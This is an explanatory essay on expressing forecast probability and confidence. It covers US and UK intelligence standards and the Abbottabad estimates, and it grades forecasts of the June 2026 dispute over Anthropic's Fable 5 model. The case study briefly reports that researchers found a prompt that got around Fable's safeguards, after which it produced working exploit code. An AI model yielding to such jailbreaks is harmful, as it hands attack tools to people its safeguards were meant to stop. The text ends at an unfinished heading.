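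Likelihood is the chance that an event happens, while confidence is how sound a basis the analyst has for stating that chance. Friedman and Zeckhauser illustrate this distinction in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* with an election forecast of 50%, which could come from a rigorous study showing an even race or from someone who has not studied the race. An analyst can also have high confidence in a low likelihood, such as the one-in-thirteen chance of drawing an ace from a shuffled deck.

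### What the American and British standards require

American intelligence analysts work under Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. The British counterpart is *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), from the government's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA). Both standards tie seven phrases to ranges of probability.

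| US term | US range | UK term | UK range (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0% to 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
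| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

The American and British scales are similar enough that a table using their terms can confuse readers from the two countries. A 42% chance is "unlikely" on the American scale but a "realistic possibility" on the British one. The British scale also has gaps between its ranges, and 50%, the largest figure in the invented row, falls in one of those gaps.

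A response table needs numbers, though it can print words beside them. Readers can't check that "unlikely", "roughly even chance" and "very unlikely" add up to 100%, or multiply them along the branches of an event tree. PHIA prefers words because readers might take a figure like 55% as more precise than the evidence allows, which is a reasonable concern for a single judgment in a written report.

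The rules on confidence are less exact. ODNI tells analysts to explain the basis for their uncertainty, including the quantity and quality of their sources and how well they understand the topic. They should also name indicators that would change their judgment. If they use a confidence level such as "high confidence", they must not put it in the same sentence as a likelihood. British analysts rate their confidence high, moderate or low after considering their information, how rigorously they have analyzed it, and how complex and volatile the situation is. They then explain what remains uncertain and, where appropriate, how to reduce that uncertainty.

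These rules have not worked very well in the United States. According to a critique from the intelligence community's own university, NIU (2024), the 2007 version of the directive never defined confidence levels. Agencies agreed on three levels but not on the criteria for them. All emphasized the quality of sources, but some also weighed the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. The 2015 revision did not end the confusion, and analysts seemed to default to "moderate" in most reports.

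The critique also calls it nonsensical to write that one country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow and then give the judgment low confidence. Something very similar did happen in 2007, when CIA director Michael Hayden briefed President Bush on a suspected Syrian nuclear reactor at al-Kibar. According to Friedman and Zeckhauser, Hayden had no real doubt that the reactor was part of a weapons program, but he could offer that conclusion only with low confidence because analysts could not find the program's other parts, such as a reprocessing facility. Bush decided that this was too weak a basis for a preemptive strike.

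Hayden's combination of high probability and low confidence makes sense if the probability comes from general knowledge and the low confidence from a lack of evidence about the particular case. Many cells in a response table are like this. For example, forecasters may be nearly sure that an accused state will deny a theft, even with no information about that state's plans. A confidence rating is more useful if it shows support from past cases separately from evidence about the present one.

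### The estimates for Abbottabad

In spring 2011, President Obama was deciding whether to raid a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where the CIA suspected Osama bin Laden was living. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) draws on published accounts of what his advisers told him. The leader of the CIA team put the chance that bin Laden was there at 95%, and Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director, put it at 60%. Most of the others said about 80%, though some went as low as 40% or 30%. Obama complained that the discussion offered "not more certainty but more confusion" and settled on about 50/50.

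Friedman and Zeckhauser think his estimate was too low. They compare the problem to drawing a marble from one of two urns without knowing which is which. If 40% of the marbles in one urn are red and 80% in the other, and either urn is equally likely, the chance of drawing red is 60%. Someone who thinks the second urn is twice as likely should say 67%. Differing estimates likewise always imply a single figure once the listener decides how credible each one is. Giving equal weight to 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% produces 69%.

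Weighting the estimates equally is debatable. The lowest, 40%, came from a "red team" told to be skeptical, and leaving it out raises the average to 78%. But the team leader who gave the 95% estimate may have been too attached to the theory, and leaving that out as well brings the average back to 70%. Reaching 50% from these estimates is hard without giving the skeptics most of the weight. Morell's caution came from his experience with the mistaken intelligence on Iraqi weapons, and Obama may have shared that caution.

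Averaging is appropriate here only because the advisers had seen much the same intelligence. Friedman and Zeckhauser describe a contrasting case in which two analysts both start with a 5% chance that a country will attack its neighbor. One learns of secret arms imports and moves to 30%, while the other learns of unannounced air force exercises and moves to 40%. Averaging these to 35% would be badly wrong, because each analyst lacks the other's evidence. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, they multiply the odds by about 8 and 13 respectively, which together raises the probability from 5% to 84%. This is another reason for panelists to discuss their evidence, as in the IDEA protocol, before anyone averages their numbers.

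Bin Laden was in the compound, so the team leader's estimate of 95% gets the best Brier score, but one outcome isn't enough to show that 95% was a better judgment than 70%.

### Reporting how far an estimate could move

If a range implies a single figure, a wide range and a narrow one with the same center should lead to the same choice today. Many people find this hard to accept because they prefer known odds to unknown ones, a preference Friedman and Zeckhauser regard as a mistake. They think the decision should instead take into account how much the estimate might change if the decision-maker waits, which they call the estimate's responsiveness. They illustrate it with three situations Obama might have faced, each starting from a 70% chance that bin Laden was in the Abbottabad compound.

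| What analysts expect to learn within a month | Estimate at the end of the month | Case for waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing | 60%, 70% or 80%, all equally likely | Weak |
| Some useful information | 80% (75% chance), 50% (20% chance) or 0% (5% chance) | Moderate |
| Possibly a definite answer | 70% (50% chance), 100% (35% chance) or 0% (15% chance) | Strong |

In every row, the possible future estimates average 70% when weighted by their probabilities, as they must, because an analyst who expects the number to rise should already have raised it. A reviewer can therefore easily check whether the statement of responsiveness is consistent with the forecast.

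The real decision depended on the same consideration. When officials first told Obama about the compound in fall 2010, he asked for more intelligence. By spring 2011 they had run out of practical ways to get it, and every week of delay gave bin Laden another chance to notice the surveillance or leave. In 2007, by contrast, Bush could wait with little risk, because the Syrian reactor was years from producing weapons-grade material and there was still more to find out.

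In the invented theft, the US government acts against foreign entities in 80% of cases if the thief's purpose was military and in 20% if it was commercial. The two purposes are equally likely, so the forecast is 50%. If investigators have a 40% chance of establishing the purpose within a week, the forecast has a 20% chance of rising to 80%, a 20% chance of falling to 20%, and a 60% chance of staying at 50%. A company that would lose little by waiting a week to decide probably should wait.

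Friedman and Zeckhauser later added the reliability of the evidence and the range of reasonable opinion as components of confidence. These matter mainly for justifying a decision to others. A jury should not convict on a hunch, however strong, and a government that sanctions another country on thin evidence may struggle to win support even if its guess is right.

The researchers tested whether people could use all three components of confidence. In one experiment, 223 national security professionals read about decisions such as a hostage rescue. The researchers randomly varied the probability that the hostages were in the compound (60% or 75%), the amount of reliable evidence, the disagreement among analysts and the chance that further investigation would change the assessment. Each component influenced how the officials evaluated the decisions. In a second experiment, 1,000 people recruited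 online could tell the components apart when making political forecasts. Neither experiment shows that officials would make better decisions in a real crisis, but the results suggest that the distinctions are clear enough to be worth reporting.

For one cell of the invented table, the result could look like this:

> There is a 50% chance that the US government's first binding step within 30 days is a measure against foreign entities. We have moderate confidence in this estimate. We started from 40 past accusations, none of which involved stolen model weights, and panelists' estimates ranged from 35% to 60%. There is a 40% chance that investigators will establish the thief's purpose within a week, which would move the estimate to about 80% or 20%.

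The word "moderate" does the least work in this statement. A reader could lose it and still know what the forecast depends on.

### What an interval around a probability can mean

An interval around a quantity is easy to interpret. If a forecaster is 90% sure that a suspended model will be offline for between 5 and 40 days, the actual number of days will fall inside or outside that range. An interval around the probability of a one-off event is harder to interpret. In the IAPS workshop, the average interval for a government-led project was 11% to 61%, but the project will either happen or not, and neither outcome would show whether the probability was in that range.

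*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* records how the workshop's organizers defined a 90% interval for participants. They asked participants to imagine a perfectly rational superforecaster who had all the information anyone could gather on the topic and the best ways of interpreting it. The interval was the range in which that forecaster's answer would probably fall. This definition makes people think about what they don't know and how they might be misreading what they do know.

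For practice, the organizers had the policy experts give intervals for forecasts on Metaculus, such as the probability that Iran would have a nuclear weapon before 2026. People can look up the answers to these questions. But guessing what a crowd of forecasters thinks is a different skill from guessing what an ideal forecaster would think, and there is no way to check whether the workshop's intervals were too narrow because nobody can consult an ideal forecaster.

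Other kinds of interval can look identical on the page.

| What the range describes | Where it comes from | What it helps with |
|---|---|---|
| An ideally informed forecaster's likely answer | Each forecaster's judgment | Seeing how much the forecasters think they are missing |
| Disagreement on the panel | The lowest and highest estimates, or the middle half of them | Deciding what to discuss |
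| Sampling error in a base rate | The number of past cases | Seeing how much the history can support |
| The estimate's likely position next week | A judgment about incoming information | Deciding whether to wait |

The expulsion forecast is based on 20 expulsions in 40 cases, so sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of roughly 35% to 65%. That interval is probably too narrow, because it doesn't account for differences between the past cases and the new one.

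A probability range is hard to interpret if nobody defines it. In the April 20, 2026 issue of the forecasting group Sentinel's weekly roundup of global risks, Sempere (2026) reported a 20% chance (5% to 40%) of continuing hostilities between the US and Iran on November 3, and a 41% chance (10% to 63%) that the Democrats would take the Senate. A regular reader commented that they could not tell whether such ranges covered the middle half of the forecasters or all of them. Sentinel replied that the ranges run from the lowest individual estimate to the highest, and that the headline figure is a geometric mean.

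A range from the lowest to the highest forecast can widen but never narrow as more forecasters join, even if the group as a whole becomes no less certain. One person can also change it substantially. In the same issue, the forecasters put the chance of a US civil war by 2030 at 1.6% (0.45% to 3.5%), or 2% (0.5% to 7%) if a compact to elect presidents by popular vote took effect. Sempere explained that one forecaster had gone from 2.5% to 7%. Without that explanation, the wider range might have looked like a general increase in uncertainty.

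Another line in the issue gave $78 billion as the aggregate 95th percentile for damage from a cyberattack over the next year, "with the median at $100B". A distribution's median can't be higher than its 95th percentile, so the $100 billion is presumably the median of the individual forecasters' 95th percentiles, but readers have to work that out. One sentence under a response table explaining what its ranges mean and how the analyst combined the estimates would prevent all of these problems.

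### How tables look more precise than they are

Even a table with well-defined intervals can imply more precision than the evidence supports, most simply by having too many cells. Splitting every row by four hidden causes, for example, produces about 80 numbers. If the analyst has 40 past cases, split evenly among the causes, each number is based on about ten cases. A response that occurred in three of those ten has a rate of 30%, with a standard error of about 14 percentage points. Splitting the table makes it look far more detailed without adding any evidence.

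A single assumption can also affect every row. Suppose an analyst assumes that an American-Chinese summit will go ahead, and therefore gives each of four actors a 70% chance of restraint. If the summit has only a 60% chance of going ahead, and each actor has a 30% chance of restraint without it, each figure should be 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 30% = 54%. All four figures are too high because of the same assumption, so their agreement doesn't make any of them more credible.

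The British standards in PHIA (2025) require analysts to distinguish judgments based on available information from those based only on assumptions, and encourage them to point out any assumption that a judgment depends on. In a response table, such an assumption fits naturally above the rows, with a note on how the numbers would change if it were false.

Omitted options are hard to notice because a row adds up to 100% whatever it leaves out. Giving "other" 5% implies a 95% chance that the listed options include what the actor will do. If that chance is really 80%, and the listed options keep their relative probabilities, a 50% estimate for measures against foreign entities should be 42%.

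Confidence ratings can add to the problem if their basis isn't stated. In the US intelligence assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election, the CIA and FBI had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win, while the National Security Agency had only "moderate confidence". *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) points out that the assessment's key judgments used none of the seven standard terms for probability. A reader could not tell whether the National Security Agency thought the claim was less likely or the evidence was weaker.

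Long calculations are the other common source of false precision. For example, Delaney's three probabilities for Chinese sabotage and an American retreat (70%, 60% and 60%) multiply to 25.2%. If each could be off by ten points, the product could be anywhere from 15% to 39%. Delaney's "about 25%" is fine, but reporting 25.2% would suggest knowledge that nobody has. Analysts should still keep the unrounded figures while they calculate, and round only the result.

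### What coarse categories throw away

One response is to replace the numbers in the cells with high, medium and low. Friedman and colleagues measured how much accuracy that would lose, using 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015 for the Good Judgment Project, the group that won the US intelligence community's forecasting tournament. The 380 yes/no questions covered topics such as elections, economic growth and nuclear tests.

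The researchers calculated Brier scores for the original forecasts. Then they divided the scale from 0% to 100% into categories, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its category, and calculated the scores again. With three equal categories, for instance, every forecast above 67% became 83.3%. The table shows the average increase in the Brier score, so higher figures mean a greater loss of accuracy.

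| Categories | All forecasters | Untrained individuals | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven, as in Directive 203 | 0.7% | 0.5% | 6.1% |
| Seven of equal width | 1.9% | 0.5% | 40.4% |
| Three, like confidence levels | 11.8% | 5.9% | 236.1% |
| Two, like "we judge" or its opposite | 31.4% | 15.0% | 562.0% |

The superforecasters' losses look enormous partly because their original scores were so good. A 98% forecast of an event that happens scores 0.0004, and rounding it to 83.3% raises the score to 0.028, which is 70 times worse but still good. When superforecasters' forecasts were rounded to three categories, the median loss was only 54.7%.

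The study provides strong evidence against using three levels but weak evidence against the seven American phrases, which barely reduced the average forecaster's accuracy. It also doesn't support reporting every percentage point. The researchers looked for the smallest number of equal categories at which they could no longer detect a typical loss of accuracy. Across the questions, this number averaged 6.1 for forecasters overall and 11.3 for superforecasters, or steps of about 16 and 9 percentage points. Both numbers of categories may be too low, since a real loss can be too small to detect. The forecasters seem to have sensed similar limits, as about three quarters of their forecasts were multiples of 5%.

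Response tables contain many small probabilities, so the results for extreme forecasts are especially relevant. For forecasts below about 14%, rounding them all to a single value slightly improved the median Brier score for forecasters as a whole, and improved the logarithmic score by more, but superforecasters lost a lot of accuracy. So most people's distinctions between 2% and 8% may be noise, even though the difference matters greatly to someone planning for a government takeover. As Friedman and Zeckhauser note, a word like "remote" doesn't help, because it could mean one in ten or one in a million.

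#### Whether the result extends to new kinds of crisis

There is some reason to think the benefit of precision extends to forecasts of how actors would respond to an AI security crisis. In the study, the benefit did not depend on the question's region, topic or time to resolution. Education and numeracy made little difference, while an hour of training in probability and working in a team both helped. The average forecast was made 76 days before its question closed, so a 30-day response table is well within the study's range.

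But the participants were forecasting the world as it was, and they could update on a stream of news. A response table forecasts what would happen after an event that has not occurred and may have no precedent. The study also left out questions with more than two possible answers, so it did not test menus of possible responses.

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) found overwhelming overconfidence in more than 60,000 assessments by national security officials from over 40 NATO allies and partners. Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025) reports that this was true of both civilians and soldiers. Rounding officials' forecasts toward the middle could make them more accurate if their extreme forecasts are too extreme, but it would discard information from every forecaster. Training is a better remedy, since the officials improved significantly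 after two minutes of it.

The rounding study therefore supports using numbers in a crisis table instead of "high", "medium" and "low", but it does not show that anyone can tell a 10% chance from a 14% chance of a response that no government has ever tried. Multiples of ten are probably precise enough for most cells, with 1%, 2% and 5% available for unlikely responses.

### Tests a reviewer can run

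A reviewer can find out fairly cheaply how much precision a particular table deserves.

The most direct test of the estimates' precision is to collect them again without showing anyone the first set. If the same forecasters change their numbers by eight points on average without any new information, a five-point gap between two of a forecaster's cells means very little. In a crisis, forecasters may not have time to forget their first answers, so a second panel can work from the same briefing. That requires a record of what the first panel saw, and PHIA already expects analysts to keep a fully referenced version of their work for audits.

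The second panel can also use a different menu, to check for partition dependence. The invented row gives 10% to an order binding US companies and 5% to a takeover or open retaliation. If a new group sees these combined in one line and gives it 8%, much of the original 15% came from listing them separately. Splitting a line that matters to the reader tests for the same effect, which would raise the line's total.

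Next, the reviewer can change the inputs by ten percentage points and see which conclusions still hold. In the earlier example, the US had a 50% chance of acting against foreign entities, and an ally had a 60% chance of acting if the US did and a 10% chance if it did not.

| Conclusion | Original figures | Least favorable figures | Survives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ally is more likely to act if the US does | 60% against 10% | 50% against 20% | Yes |
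| Both acting is more likely than the ally acting alone | 30% against 5% | 20% against 12% | Yes |
| Both acting is more likely than the US acting alone | 30% against 20% | Equal | No |
| At least one government will probably act | 55% | 40% | No |

A company could safely plan on the first two conclusions but should not plan on the last, although 55% would look like a clear enough answer in a summary. Ten points is too large a change for small probabilities, so for a 5% cell the reviewer can try 2% and 10% instead.

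Finally, the reviewer can compare the table with one that uses base rates and no judgment. Suppose 22 of the 40 hypothetical accusations against foreign states led to no binding step, 16 led to measures against foreign entities, and 2 led to something else. Adding one to each count, so that no option gets zero, gives the middle column.

| First binding step | Base rates only | Analyst's row |
|---|---|---|
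| None | 51% | 30% |
| Measures against foreign entities | 38% | 50% |
| Order binding US AI companies | 2% | 10% |
| Takeover or open retaliation | 2% | 5% |
| Other | 7% | 5% |

The analyst should be able to explain each large difference between the two columns. The higher figure for an order is easy to justify, because the older cases predate the June 2026 order against Anthropic. The 21-point drop in "none" needs a stronger defense, because it is the biggest change in the row and the coming summit is a reason to raise that figure. If the reader would make the same plans using either column, the extra work has not affected the decision. If the trigger occurs, the reviewer can score both columns to see whether the analyst's judgment improved on the historical figures.

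A group with a long record of resolved forecasts can measure its precision directly. *Precision of Sets of Forecasts* does this by slightly altering old forecasts, rescoring them, and increasing the alteration until the score becomes significantly worse. Differences smaller than that alteration were not adding detectable accuracy. Response tables will rarely supply enough resolved forecasts for this, so the group would have to use its record on ordinary political questions, which would probably overstate its precision in a crisis.

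## A resolved example: forecasts of the June 2026 Claude Fable shutdown

While Anthropic's Fable 5 was offline in June 2026, a forecaster published a table of conditional probabilities for how the dispute with the US government would end. The dispute ended eight days after the table's last full revision, so the outcomes of most of the forecasts are now known.

### The order and how it ended

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable went to the public with strong safeguards, and Mythos, which had fewer, went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers then found a prompt that got around Fable's safeguards. In response, Fable identified several software vulnerabilities and produced code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive,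 Andy Jassy, reported the finding to US officials on June 11.

Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick just after 5 p.m. the next day. The letter required government approval before any foreign national, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic, could use either model. The company couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

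American allies got no special treatment. The British prime minister, Keir Starmer, asked for an exemption for British people and companies. An administration official told the New York Post that exempting even a G7 ally would be "completely illogical", according to Awesome Capital's *Trump officials won't let G7 access* (2026), a repost of the story. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* adds that Washington reportedly saw "zero chance" of an exemption. The EU had negotiated for weeks for access to Mythos. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says that Anthropic offered access in early June and that the EU lost it within days.

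Anthropic negotiated instead of going to court, as HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes. On June 26 the government let about 100 vetted American organizations use Mythos again. On June 30 it lifted the controls on both Mythos and Fable, and Fable returned worldwide on July 1.

### The table of June 23

The forecast came from FutureSearch, a company that builds an AI forecasting system. FutureSearch's *How the US vs. Anthropic Standoff on Claude Fable Ended* (2026) preserves the version of June 23, along with the author's later grading of it. The rows of the table are hidden causes of the order, not actors, and the columns are ways the dispute could end once both sides had made their moves. The trigger had already happened, so the main unknown was why the government had acted. The author considered four explanations:

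- **Honest mistake (10%).** Officials sincerely overreacted to an ordinary flaw. Other models could do what the Amazon researchers had got Fable to do, but the government acted against only one company.
- **Dangerous capability (8%).** The model was too dangerous in anyone's hands. Mythos could find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own, but the order restricted only foreigners and left the government's own access in place.
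- **Foreign access (30%).** The government feared that an adversary would get hold of the model. The order fits this, and Anthropic had given Mythos to a South Korean telecommunications company, but there was no public evidence that it had reached China.
- **Political leverage (52%).** The order was a move in a wider fight. In February the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after it refused some military uses of its models, and the order came just after the company filed to go public.

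The author then gave probabilities for four endings under each cause. In a compromise, Americans would regain access to Fable with more government oversight, while Anthropic would keep its ban on using Claude for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In a fast restoration, the government would back off and get little in return. In a capitulation, Anthropic would concede more than it wanted to. In an impasse, the dispute would last into 2027.

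| Cause | Weight | Compromise | Fast restoration | Capitulation | Impasse | Median date of return for US users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | 10% | 45% | 36% | 8% | 11% | July 3 |
| Dangerous capability | 8% | 49% | 11% | 27% | 13% | September 18 |
| Foreign access | 30% | 54% | 26% | 8% | 12% | July 9 |
| Political leverage | 52% | 49% | 29% | 10% | 12% | July 9 |
| **Weighted total** | 100% | 50% | 27% | 11% | 12% | July 9 |

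The bottom row contains the marginal probabilities. For the first two endings, the sums are:

compromise: 0.10 × 45% + 0.08 × 49% + 0.30 × 54% + 0.52 × 49% = 50%

fast restoration: 0.10 × 36% + 0.08 × 11% + 0.30 × 26% + 0.52 × 29% = 27%

The probability of a compromise stays between 45% and 54% whatever the weights, because a weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest numbers in it. The author regarded this as a strength, since the most likely ending did not depend on being right about the government's motives. But it also means the research into those motives added very little to the forecast of the ending. Weighting each cause at 25% would have produced 49% for compromise, 26% for fast restoration, 13% for capitulation and 12% for impasse, all within three points of the published figures.

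The cause mattered much more for the return date. The median forecast for Fable's return to US users was July 3 if the order was an honest mistake and September 18 if the model was dangerous. The estimated chance that Fable would come back weakened was 58% if the model was dangerous and between 14% and 22% under the other causes. Businesses that relied on Fable therefore had good reason to care about the cause, but it mattered little to anyone who only wanted to know whether the two sides would settle.

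Because the rows are so similar, the way the dispute ended is very weak evidence of its cause. If it ended in a compromise, Bayes' rule lowers the probability of political leverage from 52% to 51% and raises that of foreign access from 30% to 32%. Other evidence may not identify the cause either. In *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, Froman lists three rival explanations and concludes that "we may never know" which one was decisive. We may therefore never be able to score the weights in the left-hand column.

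### Reconciling 33 AI forecasts

AI agents made the forecasts behind the table, and the author considered 33 of them essential. Each conditional question began with an instruction to assume one of the four causes "for this row only". One person completed the first version in two days, which would have been impossible with a panel of human forecasters.

Because dozens of separate forecasts are bound to contradict one another, the author had an AI tool compare them in pairs and point out conflicts in their probabilities, dates or reasoning. The author then either changed a number by hand or gave the forecaster more research and ran the question again. The author also reports some iteration to bring the outcomes into line with the author's own views, which makes it hard to tell how much of the agreement between rows came from the AI forecasts and how much from the editing. Using AI agents to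 check other AI agents could also compound their errors.

The main advantage of this approach was speed. The author could change the weights after important news and update every chart in an afternoon, and such news came twice in the week of the forecast.

On June 19, President Trump said that Anthropic might have endangered national security a week earlier but no longer did. The author took this as a sign that the dispute was political and would end sooner. Two days later, Senator Mark Warner revealed what the director of the National Security Agency had told him about a classified test. Mythos had reportedly broken into "almost all" of the agency's classified test systems within hours, though the journalist who relayed the claim warned against taking it literally. Warner's account made an honest mistake seem less likely and a worry about foreign access more likely.

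The first version of the forecast put political leverage below 50% and each of the other causes above 10%. By June 23, political leverage had risen to 52%, while honest mistake had fallen to 10% and dangerous capability to 8%. On June 18, the median date for Fable's return to US users was July 12. It moved to July 7 on June 20 and later to July 9.

Dangerous capability got the lowest weight, which is odd so soon after news that Mythos could break into classified systems. The author reasoned that a ban on foreigners would be a strange remedy for a model that was dangerous in anyone's hands. That is a fair point, but export controls are aimed at foreigners, so the form of the order may reflect the law available to officials more than what they wanted. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected that the order would force the company to withdraw the model altogether, Lutnick reportedly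 replied, "that's the point". The author counted this as evidence for political leverage, but it fits just as well with officials thinking the model was too dangerous for anyone to use.

#### A contradiction the editing left in place

The AI system also forecast the date of Fable's return directly, without assuming any cause. Its June 20 forecast had a median of July 2, a day earlier than the earliest median in the table (FutureSearch, 2026).

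Those figures cannot all be right. If the chance of a return by July 2 is below 50% under every cause, it must also be below 50% overall. Rounding could explain a one-day gap, but causes with 82% of the weight had a median of July 9, so the disagreement was substantial. Combining the four rows gave a median of about July 10.

The author noticed the gap and trusted the table, because the direct forecast depended on a deal that two weeks of talks had not produced. The deal came a week later. The direct forecast was off by one day and the published one by eight. This isn't strong evidence that direct forecasts are better, because the reasoning behind this one cited prediction-market prices that were also optimistic at the time. But a gap that large was a reason to check whether the rows had underrated the chance of a quick ending.

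### Scoring the ending

The Brier score for the four endings depends on which one happened. If it was a compromise, the score is

(0.50 − 1)² + (0.27 − 0)² + (0.11 − 0)² + (0.12 − 0)² = 0.35.

If it was a fast restoration, the score is

(0.50 − 0)² + (0.27 − 1)² + (0.11 − 0)² + (0.12 − 0)² = 0.81.

Giving each ending 25% would have scored 0.75 in either case. The forecast was therefore either much better than an even guess or slightly worse. (The logarithmic score would put it slightly ahead even after a fast restoration, because 27% is more than 25%.)

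The author graded the ending as a compromise because the government lifted the order in exchange for a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. The classifier stops the technique from the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but Anthropic says it also flags more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, assign staff to help with testing, and provide significant computing power. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Commerce dropped the license requirement after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments.

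There is also a good case for calling it a fast restoration. The compromise the author had described involved checking users' nationality and keeping foreign access restricted, and neither happened. The promises partly continued earlier work, since Axios had noted on the day of the order that Anthropic already had a partnership with the Commerce Department to test models before release. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes the result as effectively the status quo from before the government intervened, apart from closer cooperation.

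Compromise is probably the better label, because the classifier and the computing power were real concessions. But the person making that judgment had given compromise the highest probability, and the forecast had no resolution criterion for the endings. Either of these rules would have settled the question in advance:

- The ending is a compromise if Anthropic publicly accepts at least one specific new obligation to the government by the day the order ends.
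- The ending is a compromise if some restriction on foreign users remains when American users regain access.

The ending probably counts as a compromise under the first rule but cannot count as one under the second. Both rules would have seemed sensible on June 23, so someone has to choose between them before the outcome is known.

#### The other forecasts

Several of the yes/no forecasts have clearer outcomes. A forecast of 50% would score 0.25 on each of them.

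| Forecast on June 23 | Probability | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable returns for US users by July 1 | 29% | Yes | 0.50 |
| Fable returns for foreign users by July 1 | About 5% | Yes | 0.90 |
| A court blocks or narrows the order by the end of 2026 | 14% | No: the government lifted it first | 0.02 |
| Fable returns materially weakened | 24% | Depends on the wording | 0.06 or 0.58 |

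The author called the timing of the US return close, since July 9 was eight days off. That is fair for a dispute that could have lasted into 2027. But someone deciding whether to buy a substitute for the first week of July would have cared more about the 29% forecast, which scored worse than a 50% forecast would have.

The 24% in the last row is the weighted average of the four conditional forecasts. The author described the event as a return with "materially" reduced capability in one passage, and as a return "materially weakened or re-guardrailed" in another. Fable came back with the same underlying model and a stricter classifier, so it was re-guardrailed, but it is doubtful that its capability was materially reduced. The 24% forecast therefore scores badly under the second description and probably well under the first.

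### Why all four rows were wrong about foreign users

The author's clearest mistake, and the only one acknowledged in the grading, was about who would get access back first.

| Group | Forecast median | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| US users of Fable | July 9 | July 1 |
| Anthropic's foreign employees | Early August | Controls lifted June 30 |
| Vetted users of Mythos | December 2026 | June 26 for about 100 US organizations |
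| Foreign users of Fable | Spring 2027 | July 1 |

The Mythos forecast deserves a lower grade than the author gave it. The author counted it as correct because Mythos remained limited to vetted users, as predicted. But the author also predicted that vetted users would wait until December to regain access, and some of them were the first to get it back. If a partial return counts, that date was more than five months too late.

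The expected order was the same under all four causes, even though the AI system had forecast each group without seeing its other answers. The author called this "a useful internal consistency check", but it gave little information about accuracy, because the same system had made every forecast from the same news and the same reading of the order.

Suppose four independent forecasters each have a 20% chance of getting the order of return wrong. All four will be wrong only about once in 600 cases. If they instead all rely on a single assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, they will all be wrong in one case out of five.

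The forecasts shared the assumption that Americans would return through nationality checks. Anthropic had changed its privacy policy to allow such checks from about July 8. It could then let Americans back in while the order stayed in force, but foreigners would have to wait until the government lifted or relaxed it. The published reasoning for the honest-mistake row, where FutureSearch's median was July 3, relies on these checks, even though the government would have the least reason to keep the order after an honest mistake. But the government lifted the whole order before the checks were available, and both groups returned on the same day.

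Two of the published numbers were hard to reconcile even before the outcome was known. The chance of regaining access by July 1 was put at 29% for Americans and 5% for foreigners, which implies at least a 24% chance that only Americans would have regained access by then. But Anthropic had shut out Americans only because it could not tell them from foreigners, and the new checks were a week away. Restoring access only to Americans by July 1 would have required the government to accept a weaker check or Anthropic to speed up its own.

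A row for the Commerce Department might have exposed this problem. Its options could have been to lift the order for everyone, allow access for Americans only, keep the order unchanged, or do something else. A forecaster filling in that row would have had to assign a probability to lifting the order for everyone. The published table included that possibility only as part of "fast restoration" and some versions of "compromise", while the forecasts for each group of users implied that it was very unlikely.

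### What the prediction markets expected

Traders on the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket bet on the same dispute. A contract pays $1 if the event happens, so a price of 57 cents means roughly a 57% chance. The table below shows how the price of contracts on Fable's return for US users changed.

| Date | Market and deadline | Price |
|---|---|---|
| June 15 | Polymarket, by July 1 | 78.5% |
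| About June 17 | Kalshi, before July 1 | 57% |
| June 18 | Polymarket, by July 1 | 73% |
| June 23 | Polymarket, by July 1 | About 34% |
| June 25 | Both markets | About 30% |
| June 30 | Polymarket, by July 3 | About 24% |

The June 15 price comes from CryptoSlate's *Claude Fable 5 restored for US customers by…?* (2026), and the mid-June price from Kalshi. FutureSearch gives the next three. The last price is inferred from Orrery's *Will Claude Fable 5 be restored for US customers by July 3?*, which shows the contract at 99 cents on July 1, up about 75 points in a day.

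Polymarket's price became less accurate as the deadline approached, although prices usually become more accurate because there is less time for surprises. Fable returned on July 1, before the contract expired at midnight Eastern time that day, so the 78.5% price from June 15 scores 0.05 and the 30% price from June 25 scores 0.49 (lower is better). Traders had lowered their estimates as days passed without a deal. On June 27, Axios reported that the government could lift the limits within the coming week, but warned that the Pentagon and the National Security Agency still had to agree.

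The same fall in price improved the forecast on Kalshi. The Kalshi contract required a return before July 1, and Fable returned on July 1, so on the contract's plain wording the condition was not met. The 57% price then scores 0.32 and the later 30% price scores 0.09. FutureSearch treated the two contracts as forecasts of the same event, which mattered only because Fable returned on the one day that separated them.

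The author also noted on June 25 that both markets had fallen to about the same figure as the 29% forecast. This agreement was weak evidence for the forecast because the traders and the AI system were reading the same news, and the AI system had also been reading the market prices. The agreement between the four rows was weak evidence for the same reason.

#### The market for foreign access

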